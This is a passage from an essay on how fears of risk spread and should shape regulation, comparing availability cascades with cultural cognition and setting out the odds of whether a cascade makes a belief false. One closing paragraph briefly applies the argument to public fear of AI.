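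Their theory describes people's values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post on the same dispute, Kahan (2005) argues that egalitarians and communitarians want stricter gun laws less because they are sure the laws would save lives than because they hate what guns stand for. Hierarchists, he says, want to regulate drug use for similar reasons. Kahan's surveys showed that values and beliefs about risk are correlated, but he admitted that his confidence about which causes which came mainly from psychological theory. A colleague of Slovic's had found that survey data fitted better if values influenced beliefs than if beliefs influenced values.

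If Kahan is right, an expert who corrects the public's estimate of a danger may not address the real disagreement. Scientists may know better than the public how many people guns kill, but they have no special competence to say what kind of society the law should favour. A cost-benefit analysis can hide the choice between kinds of society.

Slovic has long argued that measuring a risk already involves judgement. Suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons of coal a year and five of them die. After the company buys new machines, 400 miners dig the same amount and three die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 5 to 3, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 5 to 7.5. The company can use the first measure to say that mining has become safer, the union can use the second to say that it has become more dangerous, and both calculations are correct.

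The money values in a cost-benefit analysis raise a similar problem. Analysts often estimate the value of preventing a death from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want $1,000 more a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, the analysts multiply $1,000 by 10,000 to get $10 million. But Kuran and Sunstein point out that pay depends on how dangerous workers think a job is, which a cascade can distort. If a scare has convinced these workers that the chance is 2 in 10,000, the true figure is $5 million, and an analysis that uses $10 million would partly reflect the scare it should protect policy from.

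Kahan also suggested that the best defence of Sunstein might be that cost-benefit arguments are dull, so people who would fight over whose way of life the law should honour may be able to discuss them calmly. He was unsure whether this was reason enough to accept Sunstein's approach. He and his co-authors wanted the public to deliberate about risk in a way that respected different values. *Risk regulation* (2006), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, described their proposals for doing so as vague and their review as better as a critique.

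The objection applies less to the 1999 article than to the book. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that people may reasonably mind one risk more than another of the same size, and that a democracy may set different priorities from those of experts.

### Values and blunders

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition results from limited reasoning and is not an alternative to it. He traced cultural differences partly to social influence. On this view, an egalitarian may fear nuclear power mostly because the people she trusts fear it. In *Laws of Fear* he had written that governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders".

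Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular beliefs as products of poor reasoning. They added that cultural values also influence experts' assessments of risk.

The two sides differ most over beliefs that are false but express a value. Suppose a woman who distrusts big companies wrongly believes that a factory's fumes cause cancer, and she wants the factory closed. If she would still want this after learning that the fumes were harmless, her demand expresses a value, and a democracy has reason to listen. Otherwise, it rested on a mistake. Nobody can put this question to millions of voters and be sure of the answers, so Sunstein's rule is hard to apply even for those who accept it.

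A reader of Kahan's post asked whether people really fear the risks they say they fear. Kahan agreed that stated and real fears might differ, but thought this mattered less in politics, because one vote changes almost nothing in the voter's own life. People can therefore use it to express who they are, much as they do in a survey. Preference falsification differs from this kind of expression because it depends on an audience. Voters still want to express their values in a secret ballot, even though they no longer face their neighbours' disapproval.

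### Does culture replace the cascade?

Cultural cognition explains some things that cascades do not. Americans who doubt global warming also tend to think that nuclear power is safe and to oppose gun control. It would be hard to explain why these opinions go together if people simply adopted whatever alarm was spreading. Shared values also explain why an alarm can spread quickly within one group but not beyond it, since people give more weight to the views of those who share their outlook.

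But values change slowly, and the scares spread quickly. Parents who bought apples in January 1989 stopped buying them in March, though they had presumably not become more egalitarian. In the early 1990s, Americans already differed about hierarchy and individual freedom, but global warming was not especially divisive. Something had to link the issue to one side, and a cascade within each side could have done so. Politicians and news outlets could also have done so by giving each side different information, without anyone copying their neighbours.

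The two theories are therefore compatible. Kuran and Sunstein already allowed for local cascades, and cultural cognition helps predict where those cascades will stop. Comparing similar places would also help, because if like-minded groups that had no contact with each other ended up on opposite sides of a new risk, values alone could not explain the difference.

Cultural cognition causes more trouble for the remedies. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces a later experiment on reasoning to the dispute with Sunstein. Kahan and others gave people a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some, the table was about a skin cream. For example, 200 users might have improved and 100 got worse, while 100 non-users improved and 20 got worse. In that case 67 percent of users improved, compared with 83 percent of non-users, but many people see the 200 and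 conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right, whatever their politics.

Other participants saw a similar table about gun control and crime. For them, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Conservatives who were good with numbers were no better than other conservatives at seeing that the table favoured gun control, and liberals gained very little from the skill when the table did not favour gun control.

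An information site might therefore do little to settle an argument that already divides people politically. It is more likely to help with subjects that do not, such as food colourings, where Americans who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts. The site would need to reach people before their views on a risk became a sign of political loyalty, and Alar might have been a good candidate in January 1989.

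### Officials can be wrong in the same way

Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, object to handing decisions to officials for a different reason. They argue that regulators, like other people, misjudge risks and fear uncertain dangers more than they should, and that the public also presses them to act on its mistakes. As a result, they argue, government policy often builds the public's biases into law instead of correcting them. They cite a study that found that 95.5 percent of behavioural economics articles recommending that people be protected from their own errors did not examine whether policymakers could do so.

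They also think officials have weaker reasons than individuals do to correct a mistake. A person who wrongly avoids a safe product bears the loss himself, whereas a regulator who wrongly bans it loses very little. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, partly funded their work.

Their argument supports insulating officials from the public as much as it undermines the idea. If public pressure is one way bias gets into policy, protecting officials from that pressure should help. But protected officials would still have their own biases, and they would hear mostly from one another. A local cascade could easily start in a small office whose members value their colleagues' approval.

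The comparison with private choice also fits some dangers better than others. Shoppers can decide whether to buy apples, but a family living beside a leaking dump cannot buy clean air. Viscusi and Gayer accept that such pollution is a traditional reason for government to act.

### When alarm does good

Kuran and Sunstein do not want to stop every cascade. They say campaigns often do good by overcoming "public torpor" and starting debate on long-neglected problems. Their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. They also say their reforms need not reduce regulation overall.

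Most of the reforms would still slow the government down, and the delay would lead to deaths if the alarm is justified. The EPA took four years to begin its special review of Alar even without a congressional committee to delay it further. For a neglected danger, the anonymous surveys are probably more useful than the committee, because they could show frightened people that others were frightened too.

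### Does a cascade make a belief false?

Kuran and Sunstein hoped that people who understood cascades would be less impressed by majorities. But a fear can spread through a cascade and still be about a real danger, as the waste dump example shows. Someone who took the lesson too far and dismissed every popular fear as a cascade could overlook such dangers.

Suppose a soil test that is right nine times in ten indicates that the dump is dangerous. If danger and safety seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds of danger are now 9 to 1. Ten residents also say that it is dangerous. If each had a separate clue that was right two times in three, the odds would rise to 9,216 to 1. If only the first two had clues and the other eight copied them, the odds would be 36 to 1. If even the first two had invented their stories, the odds would return to 9 to 1, because the soil test would still be evidence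 of danger.

The same reasoning applies to reassuring beliefs. Suppose the test indicates that the dump is dangerous, but all ten residents call it harmless. If each resident had a separate clue, the clues together would outweigh the test, and the odds would be about 114 to 1 that the dump was harmless. If eight of them had copied the first two, the odds would be 9 to 4 that it was dangerous, so learning that the belief spread by cascade would be a reason to worry more.

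The fact that a belief spread through a cascade is evidence against it only if false claims set off cascades more often than true ones. In the model with clues of this quality, a cascade settles on the truth four times in five. Real cascades may do worse because people exaggerate and campaigners choose their examples, but the three case histories are not enough to determine how much worse.

Social pressure can also affect the evidence. Scientists may be slower to publish reassuring results during a scare, or alarming ones when calm is the respectable opinion. The remedy is to ask which results are missing and how good the published ones are. The weakness of the Love Canal chromosome study, for example, did not depend on public fear.

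The same reasoning applies when critics call fear of AI a self-reinforcing cycle. If they are right, the number of Americans who fear that AI will end the human race is poor evidence that it will. But that wouldn't make the arguments about whether anyone could control a machine much more intelligent than people any stronger or weaker. And if AI researchers were calm before 2023 partly because their colleagues were, their calm was poor evidence that AI was safe.

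Similarly, Kuran and Sunstein want judges to ask whether an agency has plausible evidence that its rule will do more good than harm. They do not expect judges to recognise cascades, or to strike down a rule merely because a cascade produced it.
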